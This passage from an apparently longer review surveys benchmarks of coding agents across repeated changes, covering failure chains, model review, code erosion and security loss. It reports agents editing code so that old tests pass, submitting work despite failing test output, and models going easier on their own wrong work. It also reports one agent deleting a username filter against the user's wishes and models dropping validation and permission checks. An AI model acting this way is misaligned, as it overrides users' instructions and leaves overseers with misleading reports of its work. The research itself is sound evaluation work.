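so the strict score is close to what one would expect if each request had an independent 5 percent chance of failure. The contrast between 95 percent of requests and 51 percent of chains is the study's most striking result, but it would appear even if mistakes did no harm at all to later work. The evidence that they do harm has to come from other comparisons.

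A constant chance of a first failure at each request, fitted separately to each model, predicts the model's strict score to within three percentage points. However, the observed chance was higher in the last five requests than in the first five for all ten models, and for GPT-6 Astra it doubled from 3.3 to 6.7 percent. Pooling easy and hard chains should make the average chance fall over time, as in METR's data, because harder chains tend to fail earlier and leave the easier ones. The risk within a typical chain therefore probably rises as the chain gets longer, perhaps because there is more earlier work to break.

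In one model family, the fitted chance of a first failure fell from about 6 percent per request for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to under 3 percent for Opus 5.5, released in September. This is a large improvement, and it came from the kind of gradual progress that defenders of incremental fixes point to. Even at the newer rate, an agent would get through 100 requests without a failure only about 6 percent of the time.

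Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models on 58 of the chains in three other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, and none completed more chains than in the simple harness of the main experiment. Switching to a different model offers limited protection because models tend to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected if the positions were independent.

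### How one chain broke

One chain comes from cleo, a Python library for writing command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators named `command`, `argument` and `option`. Decorators are labels that a programmer places above a function to tell the library how to use it. Either `argument` or `option`, used alone, had to register the function as a command. GPT-5.6 wrote this correctly and passed the tests.

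Request 9 required the three decorators to work together on one function, with the command decorator completing the registration. It did not specify what an argument or option decorator should do when used alone. GPT-5.6, in a new conversation, searched the project for existing behaviour to preserve. It found that the latest commit had just added the decorators, and wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". GPT-5.6 had made that commit itself, for request 8. It rewrote the argument and option decorators so that they no longer registered anything by themselves. After checking the new combined form and passing all 41 of the application's visible tests, it reported the work as complete.

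The new hidden test passed, but two of the 197 tests of earlier behaviour failed. Both kept failing for the rest of the chain, and the agent caused another failure at request 16. Five other models passed request 9 on their first attempt, so the project contained enough information to get it right. The remaining four models failed the same two tests, and Opus 4.8 did so in all eight of its attempts.

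A programmer who remembered request 8 would have been less likely to make this mistake, and results in the study's appendices suggest that memory matters a great deal. In earlier runs, where one conversation continued through the whole chain, four of the same models got all 20 requests right on their first attempt in 44 to 66 percent of chains, compared with about a third when each request started a new conversation. Nobody designed the two sets of runs as a comparison, so the gap is only suggestive. If it holds up, keeping old requests where the agent can read them would be a simple way to prevent some of these failures, although a single conversation cannot continue for years.

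### Separating authorship from verification

Once a chain had gone wrong, it seldom recovered. Only 27 percent of the tests that failed at some point passed again, so the repair rate r in the two-state model was low. On the models' first attempts, 73 percent of all requests left every test passing, 9 percent introduced a new failure, and 18 percent introduced no new failure but left an earlier one in place. Cuadron and Gupta report that models complete 66 to 84 percent of requests within chains, but their grader counts a request as incomplete while an earlier failure remains. Most of the fall from 95 percent therefore comes from unrepaired earlier mistakes.

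New failures were also more common on requests that started from a broken project (16 percent) than on those that started from a clean one (7 percent). This alone does not show that the broken code caused the new failures, since agents may be worse at writing code that is easy to extend, or the chains that break may contain harder requests.

To test the first explanation, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same request on two versions of a project. The human version contained the developers' code. The agent version contained the model's own code, retried until it passed the tests for every request so far. Across eleven models, success on the agent version ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the human version, and the average difference was about one point. Verified agent code was therefore nearly as good a base as human code. The comparison includes only steps in a chain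 that a model could reach with verified code, so it provides little evidence about the requests on which agents kept failing.

The researchers then restored projects to the point where an agent had just failed a request without noticing, and issued the next request as if nothing were wrong. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so that the old mistake would not count twice. Averaged across five models, the new request failed 27 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the previous request had passed.

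Some of that gap comes from harder requests, because difficult work tends to come in clusters. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had three models attempt the same requests again, this time on the developers' code.

| Model | Next request fails after a verified pass | Next request fails after an unnoticed miss | The same requests fail on developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
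| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns give the fair comparison, in which the broken project lowers scores by 9 to 19 points. For Fable 5, the difficulty of the requests accounts for half of the original gap. The remaining difference is uncertain enough that it could be zero, because each request got only two attempts on the developers' code. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are clearer.

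The difference was still 14 to 26 points when the next request did not touch the code for the missed request, though these estimates are very uncertain. This may be because new code can depend on a faulty function without editing it. An agent that misunderstood one part of a project may also have written other parts badly, in ways the tests had not yet exposed. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations because the developers' version removes all of the agent's code, not just the known mistake.

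Mistakes also seem to add up. In the main runs, success rates averaged across the ten models were 93 percent for requests that built on no failed requests, 88 percent for those that built on one, 82 percent for two, and 74 percent for three or more. However, agents were already struggling in the projects with many mistakes, so these figures do not measure the effect of each extra mistake.

### Why the agents did not notice

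Cuadron and Gupta trace the failures to four causes. Regressions were the most common cause of a chain's first failure, accounting for 44 percent. In most of these, the agent broke something it had built for an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. In 38 percent of first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only earlier behaviour broke, so a shop owner who tried only the new feature would have accepted the work.

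In 14 percent of all failures, agents left out part of the requested work. In another 18 percent, they wrote the wrong logic, or correct code that the program never reached. A language model assigned these labels, and in an earlier check two models chose the same label only 55 percent of the time, so these percentages are rough.

The last cause is trust in the agents' own tests. Agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions, but a passing run barely predicted whether the work was right. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions. The tests may still have helped agents find and fix mistakes before submitting, but neither an agent nor its harness can treat a final passing run as evidence that no mistake remains.

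Tests that models write from the request alone can be unreliable. In a separate experiment, four models wrote such tests, and Cuadron and Gupta ran them on the developers' correct code, which passed only 30 to 56 percent of the test suites. A harness that rejected every submission until tests like these passed would often lead the agent to abandon a correct answer.

In at least 43 of 300 sampled silent misses from the earlier runs, the agent submitted its work even though its own test output had named a test that later failed in grading. Such evidence can be hard to interpret, as it was in the lkml chain, which comes from a library that reads and writes files for a data-analysis tool. Two old visible tests were failing because the format they checked had been changed on purpose for an earlier request. While working on an unrelated request, Fable 5 changed the format back to make them pass,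 which broke the earlier work. It happened to restore the right format three requests later, and the chain ended with every test passing.

### Asking another model to check

If agents cannot judge their own work, another model might be able to. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished pieces of work to review. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were not told which model had written the code, and they could write and run tests before deciding.

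When judging whether work was correct, the models were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient, accepting 77 to 95 percent of the wrong work. The three GPT models were strict, rejecting 41 to 58 percent of the correct work. The GPT models were less strict with their own work, accepting 68 to 82 percent of it when it was wrong, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models' wrong work.

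In practice, most submissions are right, which makes a poor reviewer even less useful. Suppose 86 of 1,000 submitted changes are wrong, in line with the rate of new failures in the chains. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, would catch about 20 of these and reject about 70 correct changes. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 50 but reject more than 530 correct ones.

The test was hard because the model that wrote the faulty work had already missed the mistakes in it, and some of the work may have failed only because a hidden test was stricter than the request. But a reviewer needs to catch the mistakes that an author misses. The experiment did not cover reviewers that know more about the project or its owner's intentions.

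### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also tested a minimal outside check. Whenever the chain's hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, the agent got one chance to repair the code before the next request. It saw the original request again and a message that verification had failed, but was not told what was wrong.

The message, which carried one bit of outside information, raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, which went from 46 to 69 percent. With the message, GLM-5.3 slightly outperformed Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, working without it. The gains for the three GPT models were small enough to be due to chance.

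The message also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, because the agent started the repair in a new conversation and had to work out again how its code worked before changing it. Even with the best model, more than a quarter of chains still failed.

A successful repair seems to remove the danger to later work. In runs that kept one conversation throughout, the next request failed about as rarely after a repair as after work that was correct from the start. But easy mistakes are more likely to be repaired, so this comparison makes repairs look more effective than they are. Across all cases in which the agent received the message, whether or not the repair worked, the next request failed 20 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent without the message.

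Agents repaired many more of their misses when they were told which tests had failed, rather than only that something had failed. With the test names, Opus 5.5 repaired 45 percent of its misses in one round, compared with 17 percent without them. GPT-6.1 repaired 37 percent with the names and 13 percent without. Rounds with the names also broke earlier behaviour more often, about 12 percent of the time, because the agents changed more code.

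Repeating the bare message was a poor substitute for naming the tests. Opus 5.5 repaired only 29 percent after four rounds. In the runs that kept one conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 54 percent and Kimi K3 repaired 59 percent after eight rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first four. In those runs, naming the tests once achieved about as much as repeating the message for three rounds.

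People who check software also make mistakes, so Cuadron and Gupta had the checker reject some correct work at random. In runs that kept one conversation, agents almost always left this work correct, and rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points. Rejecting half of them removed most of the checker's benefit. False alarms did more harm when each repair started in a new conversation. When the checker rejected one correct submission in ten, Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in nearly 10 percent of the needless repairs. It completed no more chains than it had without a checker when half of its correct work was rejected.

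These experiments used the benchmark's own hidden tests as the checker, so its reports always matched the test results, apart from the deliberate false alarms. A person would miss some failures. The shop's owner, for example, could try the checkout with a €200 basket and get the right price, as the agent's test did. The eight-point gain is therefore closer to the most this kind of message could achieve than to what a busy owner would get, although an owner who can describe what went wrong may do better than one who only reports a failure.

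### How much to trust the scores

A hidden test can be wrong too. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined SWE-Milestone, another benchmark of repeated changes. In 25 of its 98 graded tasks, a test depended on a name or file path that the task description never gave and the agent could not have inferred. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular benchmark of single tasks, are broken.

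BOBA-Bench has more safeguards but still has this problem. A model that reran suspicious cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, or 17 percent, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. If 17 percent of first failures disappeared, the average strict score would rise from 39 to roughly 46 percent, and most chains would still contain at least one mistake. Cuadron and Gupta have planned a human review of a sample of the requests but have not yet carried it out.

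The projects are also narrower than most commercial software. All are in Python, and half had fewer than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began. Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, could reproduce 14 to 19 percent of sampled code changes almost word for word from memory. They did not do measurably better on the projects they remembered, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an advantage.

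No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Cuadron and Gupta have released the chains, tests and run records so other researchers can check the work. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broad finding some separate support. It found that testing agents on single tasks overstates their abilities by up to 20 points because it hides the effects of past mistakes.

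Fixed tests also make the agent's job easier because the request can be written to cover everything they check. The typical BOBA-Bench request, written this way, is about 490 words long, whereas the shop's owner wrote one sentence.

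## How code quality and working features decline over repeated changes

A program can pass all its tests while becoming harder to change, because tests only check whether it works now. Programmers described this kind of decline long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated what became known as Lehman's laws of software evolution. One is that a program in real use must keep changing or become less and less useful. Another is that its complexity grows as it changes unless someone works to reduce it.

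In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shortcuts in code to borrowing money. A shortcut saves time but makes later changes take longer until somebody tidies the code, much as a borrower pays interest until the loan is repaid. Programmers call this technical debt. An unattended agent can accumulate it quickly because nobody reads the code between changes.

### Code that passes today's tests and resists tomorrow's change

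*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. One task is to build a program that searches source code. The first version only has to find exact words and simple text patterns in Python files. The second request adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches that match the structure of code instead of its text, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

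An agent can pass the first set of tests either with Python logic scattered through the whole program or with a modular design that keeps everything about a language in one replaceable part. The tests don't measure this difference. At the second request, and again at the fifth, the scattered program needs rewriting in many places, while the modular one needs one new part per language.

SlopCodeBench contains 36 problems, each with three to eight requests, for a total of 196. Orlanski and colleagues call these requests checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder and designs the program itself. At each checkpoint, it starts a new conversation and sees only the new request and the code it left behind. The requests describe what the program should do when run, not how to organise its code, and the agent can't see any of the tests. The researchers tested 15 models, using only Python.

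They also scored the structure of the code after every checkpoint, regardless of whether the tests passed. The first score uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. The shop's discount rule has one condition, so its complexity is 2, and the members' case raises it to 3. Each function f gets a mass that combines its complexity CC(f) with its length in lines:

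mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4, and one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20. The ten small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. If the agent splits the large function into five smaller ones, none with a complexity above 10, erosion drops to zero even though the program still makes all the same decisions.

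The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = (lines that are duplicated or match a pattern) / (all lines)

Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool. Over eight checkpoints, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent first used a standard library routine to read the user's options, but by the end it had replaced this with a handwritten loop that had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

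Copying caused most of the growth in verbosity, as duplicated code increased by 96 percent while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, suggests that training may contribute, since some common training methods reward longer answers. It adds that the studies behind this idea did not look at code quality directly.

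### How agents compare with human projects

Human projects decline too. Orlanski and colleagues collected 473 open-source Python projects and sampled up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
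| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agents' runs, but much more slowly. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones.

The last two rows are the least reliable. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled commits, often in a far larger program where even a big change moves the average only slightly. The list of wasteful patterns also came partly from watching agents, so it probably covers their bad habits better than people's. Some duplication is also deliberate. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models. The gap in average erosion is harder to explain away because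 it does not depend on the list of wasteful patterns and uses an established complexity threshold of 10.

### Asking for better code, and measuring it

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to prevent the decline. One listed faults to avoid, such as huge functions and long chains of conditions, and the other told the agent to plan before writing and tidy up afterwards. Both produced better code from the start. The researchers report an improvement of up to a third in their abstract, but up to 62 percent for erosion and 35 percent for verbosity in the main text. Their averages over whole runs are closer to the larger figures. With the list of faults, erosion in GPT-5.5's code fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21.

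The prompts did little to slow the decline that followed. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4, when given the list of faults, finished with better code than it started with. The prompts also raised the cost of a checkpoint by about 12 percent. GPT-5.5's code passed every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints with the plain prompt, the best result of any model, but at only 9.2 percent with the list of faults.

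An agent reads a prompt once per request, but a harness can measure the code after every edit. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this kind of measurement on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Whenever the agent changed code, the harness listed each changed function with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify it. In control runs, the agent received the same instructions equally often but without measurements.

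In the control runs, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Haiku to 0.70 for Luna. With the measurements, it fell almost to zero for all four models and stayed very low at every checkpoint. For Haiku, the reminder alone produced most of the reduction. The measurements are an incremental fix that required only a small addition to the harness, and they removed a decline that better prompts had not.

Much of the gain came from splitting functions into smaller ones, as in the worked example above. Chapados and colleagues checked this by merging single-use helper functions back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained. The total number of branches in those models' programs fell by 14 to 21 percent, so the agents did simplify some of the logic, but much less than a score of almost zero suggests.

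### Whether messy code makes agents fail

SlopCodeBench offers little evidence that erosion makes later changes harder. The share of checkpoints at which the core features of the new request worked fell from 64.6 percent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 percent at the last. This figure leaves out tests of earlier features, so old failures cannot explain the fall. Erosion could explain it, but the later requests may also be harder. Matching the structure of code, for example, is harder than matching its text. Orlanski and colleagues had no well-built version of each program from which agents could attempt the same requests, so they could not separate the effect of erosion from that of harder requests.

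Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The program's length was a better but still weak predictor of failure, with a correlation of −0.21. Length was also the best predictor of the next checkpoint's cost, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.17 for erosion. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled over a run, probably in good part because there was more code to read.

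Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran a more direct test. They made a clean and a messy version of each of six projects, with the same external behavior. For three projects, agents made the messy version from clean code by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents made the clean version by cleaning up messy code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version and was not told which version it had.

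The agent passed the hidden tests equally often on clean and less clean code. On clean code it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that users pay for, and returned 34 percent less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser that defined "clean" in the study, so the company stood to gain from a difference in the pass rate. Each trial covered only one change, so the study does not show whether these small differences add up over many changes.

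In the feedback experiment, too, removing nearly all the measured erosion did not detectably improve correctness. On SlopCodeBench, agents that received reports on both complexity and untested lines passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than the control group, though the margin of error just includes zero. Some other analyses by Chapados and colleagues suggest a small real loss. They expect cleaner structure to help in programs of millions of lines, which is plausible but untested. They also describe these newer models' pass rates on SlopCodeBench as close to saturation. Those rates are the share of individual tests passed, so they are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 14.8 percent, which counts only checkpoints where every test passed.

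### Measuring progress over many rounds

Other benchmarks test only whether the code's features keep working, not how it is structured. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 real Python projects. The versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and the agents have to get from the earlier one to the later one. One agent, the architect, reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The system then runs the tests, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

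After each round, the system counts the tests that the current code c passes, n(c), and compares this with the starting version c₀ and the target version c*:

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) otherwise

If the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100, an agent that reaches 90 scores 0.5, and one that drops to 60 scores −0.25. EvoScore combines the scores from all N rounds into a weighted average:

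EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N

When γ (gamma) is 1, every round counts the same. When it is larger, later rounds count more. Take one agent that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 over three rounds, and another that scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. At γ = 1 both have an EvoScore of 0.47. At γ = 2 the weights are 2, 4 and 8, which gives

(2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3) / 14 = 0.40

for the agent whose work declined and

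(2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.6) / 14 = 0.53

for the one whose work improved. The choice of γ matters in practice. As it increased, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the ranking, while those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose.

EvoScore rewards agents that avoid late setbacks. Chen and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of maintainable code, because they expect badly organised code to hold an agent back in later rounds. But a capable agent could also score highly despite the difficulties its own bad code causes, so EvoScore is better read as a measure of sustained progress.

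Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the programmer agent was told not to run any tests. A normal coding agent would have caught some of these regressions before finishing its round. Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. That is weak evidence of a trend, since 20 coin tosses produce 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

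Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. This is the study's most encouraging result for defenders of incremental fixes. The newest models it covers are already several generations old.

### New features arrive while old ones break

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark earlier called EvoClaw, divides the development of seven open-source projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. It compares agents' work on the same milestones in two settings. In the continuous setting, an agent works through a project's milestones, building on its own earlier code. In the independent setting, it starts each milestone from the developers' code.

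For each milestone, recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with those it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that makes nine of ten required tests pass but breaks ten old ones has a recall of 0.9, a precision of 0.5 and a score of 0.64.

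In *EvoClaw*, frontier models scored above 80 percent on independent milestones. In the continuous setting, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38 percent, and no model fully completed more than 13.4 percent of milestones. The paper's conference page mistakenly gives the 13.4 percent as a share of projects. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 percent on independent milestones and 21 percent on continuous ones.

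As a project went on, recall grew almost linearly while precision levelled off. The agents added features at a steady pace but also kept breaking old ones, and the damage accumulated.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Ding found that a quarter of these milestones have tests that depend on unstated names or file paths. Some of those names may appear in the developers' earlier code but not in the agent's, which would make the continuous setting harder for reasons unrelated to code quality. Deng and colleagues also found improvement from one model generation to the next, with exceptions. The Claude 4.6 models clearly beat their 4.5 predecessors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for coding, did much worse than the general model.

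### Requirements that change their mind

The requirements in SWE-Milestone follow what the developers eventually built, but software owners' requests are less orderly. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total. Every task includes at least one correction and one request that conflicts with an earlier one. After each round, hidden tests check every requirement still in force.

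The researchers scored 13 agents in two ways. The multi-round score counts a round if at least one of four attempts reaches it with every test passing. The single-round score is the agent's success rate when it starts each round from a correct reference solution.

| Agent | Multi-round score | Single-round score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 |

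The agent that was best at single rounds came third over whole tasks. But a run ends at its first failure and every later round counts as zero, so much of the gap between single-round and whole-task results comes from the scoring. The multi-round pass rate fell from 46.7 percent at round 1 to 7.7 percent at round 10. Losing about 18 percent of the surviving runs each round would produce the same fall, even if the work got no harder. Shen and colleagues also report that agents could complete 57 percent of their failed rounds when they started from the reference solution. The scoring affects this figure too, because a round can count as failed when the agent never got to attempt it.

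Agents passed 43 percent of early rounds that only added something, 32 percent of those that corrected earlier behaviour, and 25 percent of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. Lehman's law of continuing change covers all three types of request, but most benchmarks consist mainly of additions. To overturn an old rule, an agent must find every place where the code still follows it. For example, the shop's owner might ask the agent to leave shipping out of the discount after all.

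### Why verified agent code can still be a good base

These declines seem to conflict with Cuadron and Gupta's finding that verified agent code is nearly as good a base for the next request as human code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They had agents attempt the second and third changes in 100 three-change sequences from 50 Python projects, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own. The study covered five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

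Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' code. The gap grew to 14 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Pan and colleagues then divided the cases by whether the agent's code passed all earlier tests before the new task began. It failed at least one in two thirds of cases. In those, agents completed the new task 7.6 points less often than on the developers' code, and every test passed at the end in only 1.9 percent. In the remaining third, agents completed the new task slightly more often on their own code than on the developers' (56.6 against 54.3 percent), but the difference could be due to chance.

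Most of the measured harm from building on agents' work therefore comes from unrepaired mistakes. This fits the studies of erosion and cleanliness, in which messy structure alone hardly affected success. It also explains most of the apparent conflict between the benchmarks that show large declines, which let failures accumulate, and the comparisons that show almost none, which use only code that has passed its tests.

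In one case from Pan and colleagues' study, tests missed a problem that caused failures two requests later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had done this by defining two replacement names for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task touched. Both versions passed the tests for that request and the next. By the third request, the file contained newer code from the project's history that used the replacement names, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests. The comparison is a little unfair, since the developers wrote that newer code for their own version. Still, like technical debt, the agent's fix dealt with the symptom and left the general problem in place.

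The experiments also differ in who designed the program and how long its history runs.

| Benchmark | Who designed the program | Changes in one run |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | The agent | 3 to 8 large ones |
| EvoCode-Bench | The agent in at least half of the tasks | 5 to 15 |
| SWE-CI | Human developers | Up to 20 rounds |
| SWE-Milestone | Human developers | 9 to 23 |
| Pan and colleagues | Human developers | 3 small ones |
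| BOBA-Bench | Human developers | 20 |

The two comparisons that favour verified agent code both take place inside projects that people designed, where an agent can copy the existing organisation and add to it. A typical change in Pan and colleagues' study involved 17 lines in a single file, which gives an agent little opportunity to make a bad design decision. In SlopCodeBench, the agent makes the large design decisions itself and has to build its later changes on them.

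Agents seem to write differently in human projects than in programs they design themselves. In SWE-CI, all 20 models solved problems by changing fewer lines than the human developers did, whereas the code in SlopCodeBench was bloated. The SWE-CI models' code was still worse organised by one standard index of maintainability, perhaps because the developers had used the extra lines to divide the program into sensible parts. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) adds that the effect of a prompt's wording on the structure of new code depends on the architecture that receives it. A good human design may therefore limit some of the agents' bad habits, in which case results from human projects would not apply to programs that agents design from the start.

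The length of the history also matters. In Pan and colleagues' study, the disadvantage on the new task grew from 4 points at the second change to 7 at the third, where the code contained two earlier agent changes instead of one. Technical debt in the older sense builds up over years, and three verified changes, or even twenty, may be too few to reveal it. A decisive experiment would let an agent design a program, verify and repair it after each of a hundred requests, and then compare the results of request 101 on that program and on one that people had built to the same specification. None of these studies comes close to that, so the long-term effect of an agent's design on a shop it wrote from the start remains unmeasured, even if every change passes a thorough outside check.

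## How security weakens through repeated revision and untrusted input

Even thorough tests mostly check that software does what its users want. Security depends on how well the software blocks misuse, and tests cover that only if their author anticipated the misuse. A program can therefore keep every feature through many changes while becoming easier to attack. Agents can cause this by dropping protections as they revise code, and outsiders can cause it through the text that agents read.

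### A check that disappears

Suppose the shop's code checks that the quantity of each item in an order is at least 1 before it computes the price. The owner asks the agent to make the checkout faster. The agent rewrites the calculation to handle all the items at once and leaves out the check, perhaps because the web page already stops customers from entering smaller numbers. The tests use quantities of one, two or three, so they all pass. But someone can send an order to the server without using the page, and the shop would now accept an order for one €100 coat and minus one pair of €90 shoes, for a total of €10.

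When a feature breaks, customers complain, and their complaints act as a late outside check. An honest customer would never notice a missing protection, which causes no trouble until somebody looks for it. The repair rate r for such an error can stay near zero for years. Agents have also removed protections deliberately. In one case from the incident catalogue *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), an agent deleted a username filter against the user's wishes.

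### Ten rounds of improvement

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) ran an early experiment on how code loses security through repeated revision, described in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*. They began with ten short C and Java programs for jobs such as storing passwords. Neither experts nor static analysers (tools that search code for known dangerous patterns without running it) had found any flaws in them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then revised the programs in 40 chains of ten successive revisions each, with no human intervention, producing 400 revised versions. Depending on the chain, the prompts asked for new features, more speed, better security, or just "better" code.

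The researchers counted 387 distinct flaws. Versions averaged 2.1 flaws in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In one chain, the model removed a check on memory limits in the first round when asked to make the program faster, and by the seventh the program was managing its own memory, with several serious flaws. Requests for better security also introduced some flaws, such as when the model replaced standard encryption functions with faulty ones of its own. The paper's headline figure, a 37.6 percent rise in critical flaws after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the starting programs had no known flaws, so the comparison must begin with a later version.

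*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but larger experiment, with the same four aims and 24 small Python and Java programs, each with its own tests. GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each revised every program for ten rounds per aim, producing 288 chains of revisions. After ten rounds, the number of serious flaws found by a static analyser had risen in 10.5 percent of GPT-5-Nano's chains, 6.2 percent of Sonnet's and 4.2 percent of DeepSeek's. Other chains improved, and the average number of serious flaws rose slightly for GPT-5-Nano but not for the other two models.

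The same paper's much higher figure of 43.7 percent comes from a separate run of 96 chains with the older GPT-4o, in which the researchers counted flaws of every severity. That run can be compared with the 2025 study according to what the revisions were meant to achieve.

| Aim of the revisions | Distinct flaws found (Shukla and colleagues) | Chains that ended with more flaws (Chen and colleagues) |
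|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Speed | 124 | 38.2% |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 44.5% |
| Security | 38 | 28.6% |

In both studies, requests for features did the most harm and requests for security did the least. The design implies 24 chains for each kind of request, but none of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of chains, so they are approximate.

### Tests and static analysis as gates

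A static analyser detects only the flaws its rules cover, so rejecting every revision that fails the tests or adds a flaw the analyser flags can still let vulnerabilities through. The analyser may flag a database query built in a dangerous way, but it has no rule requiring this shop to check its quantities. Chen and colleagues describe two cases that the analyser missed. When asked to simplify some code, the model deleted the function that validated users' input. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission check.

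To count these hidden losses, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after each chain. They then compared seven ways of working with GPT-5-Nano.

| Safeguard | Chains with more serious flaws visible to the analyser | Chains with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
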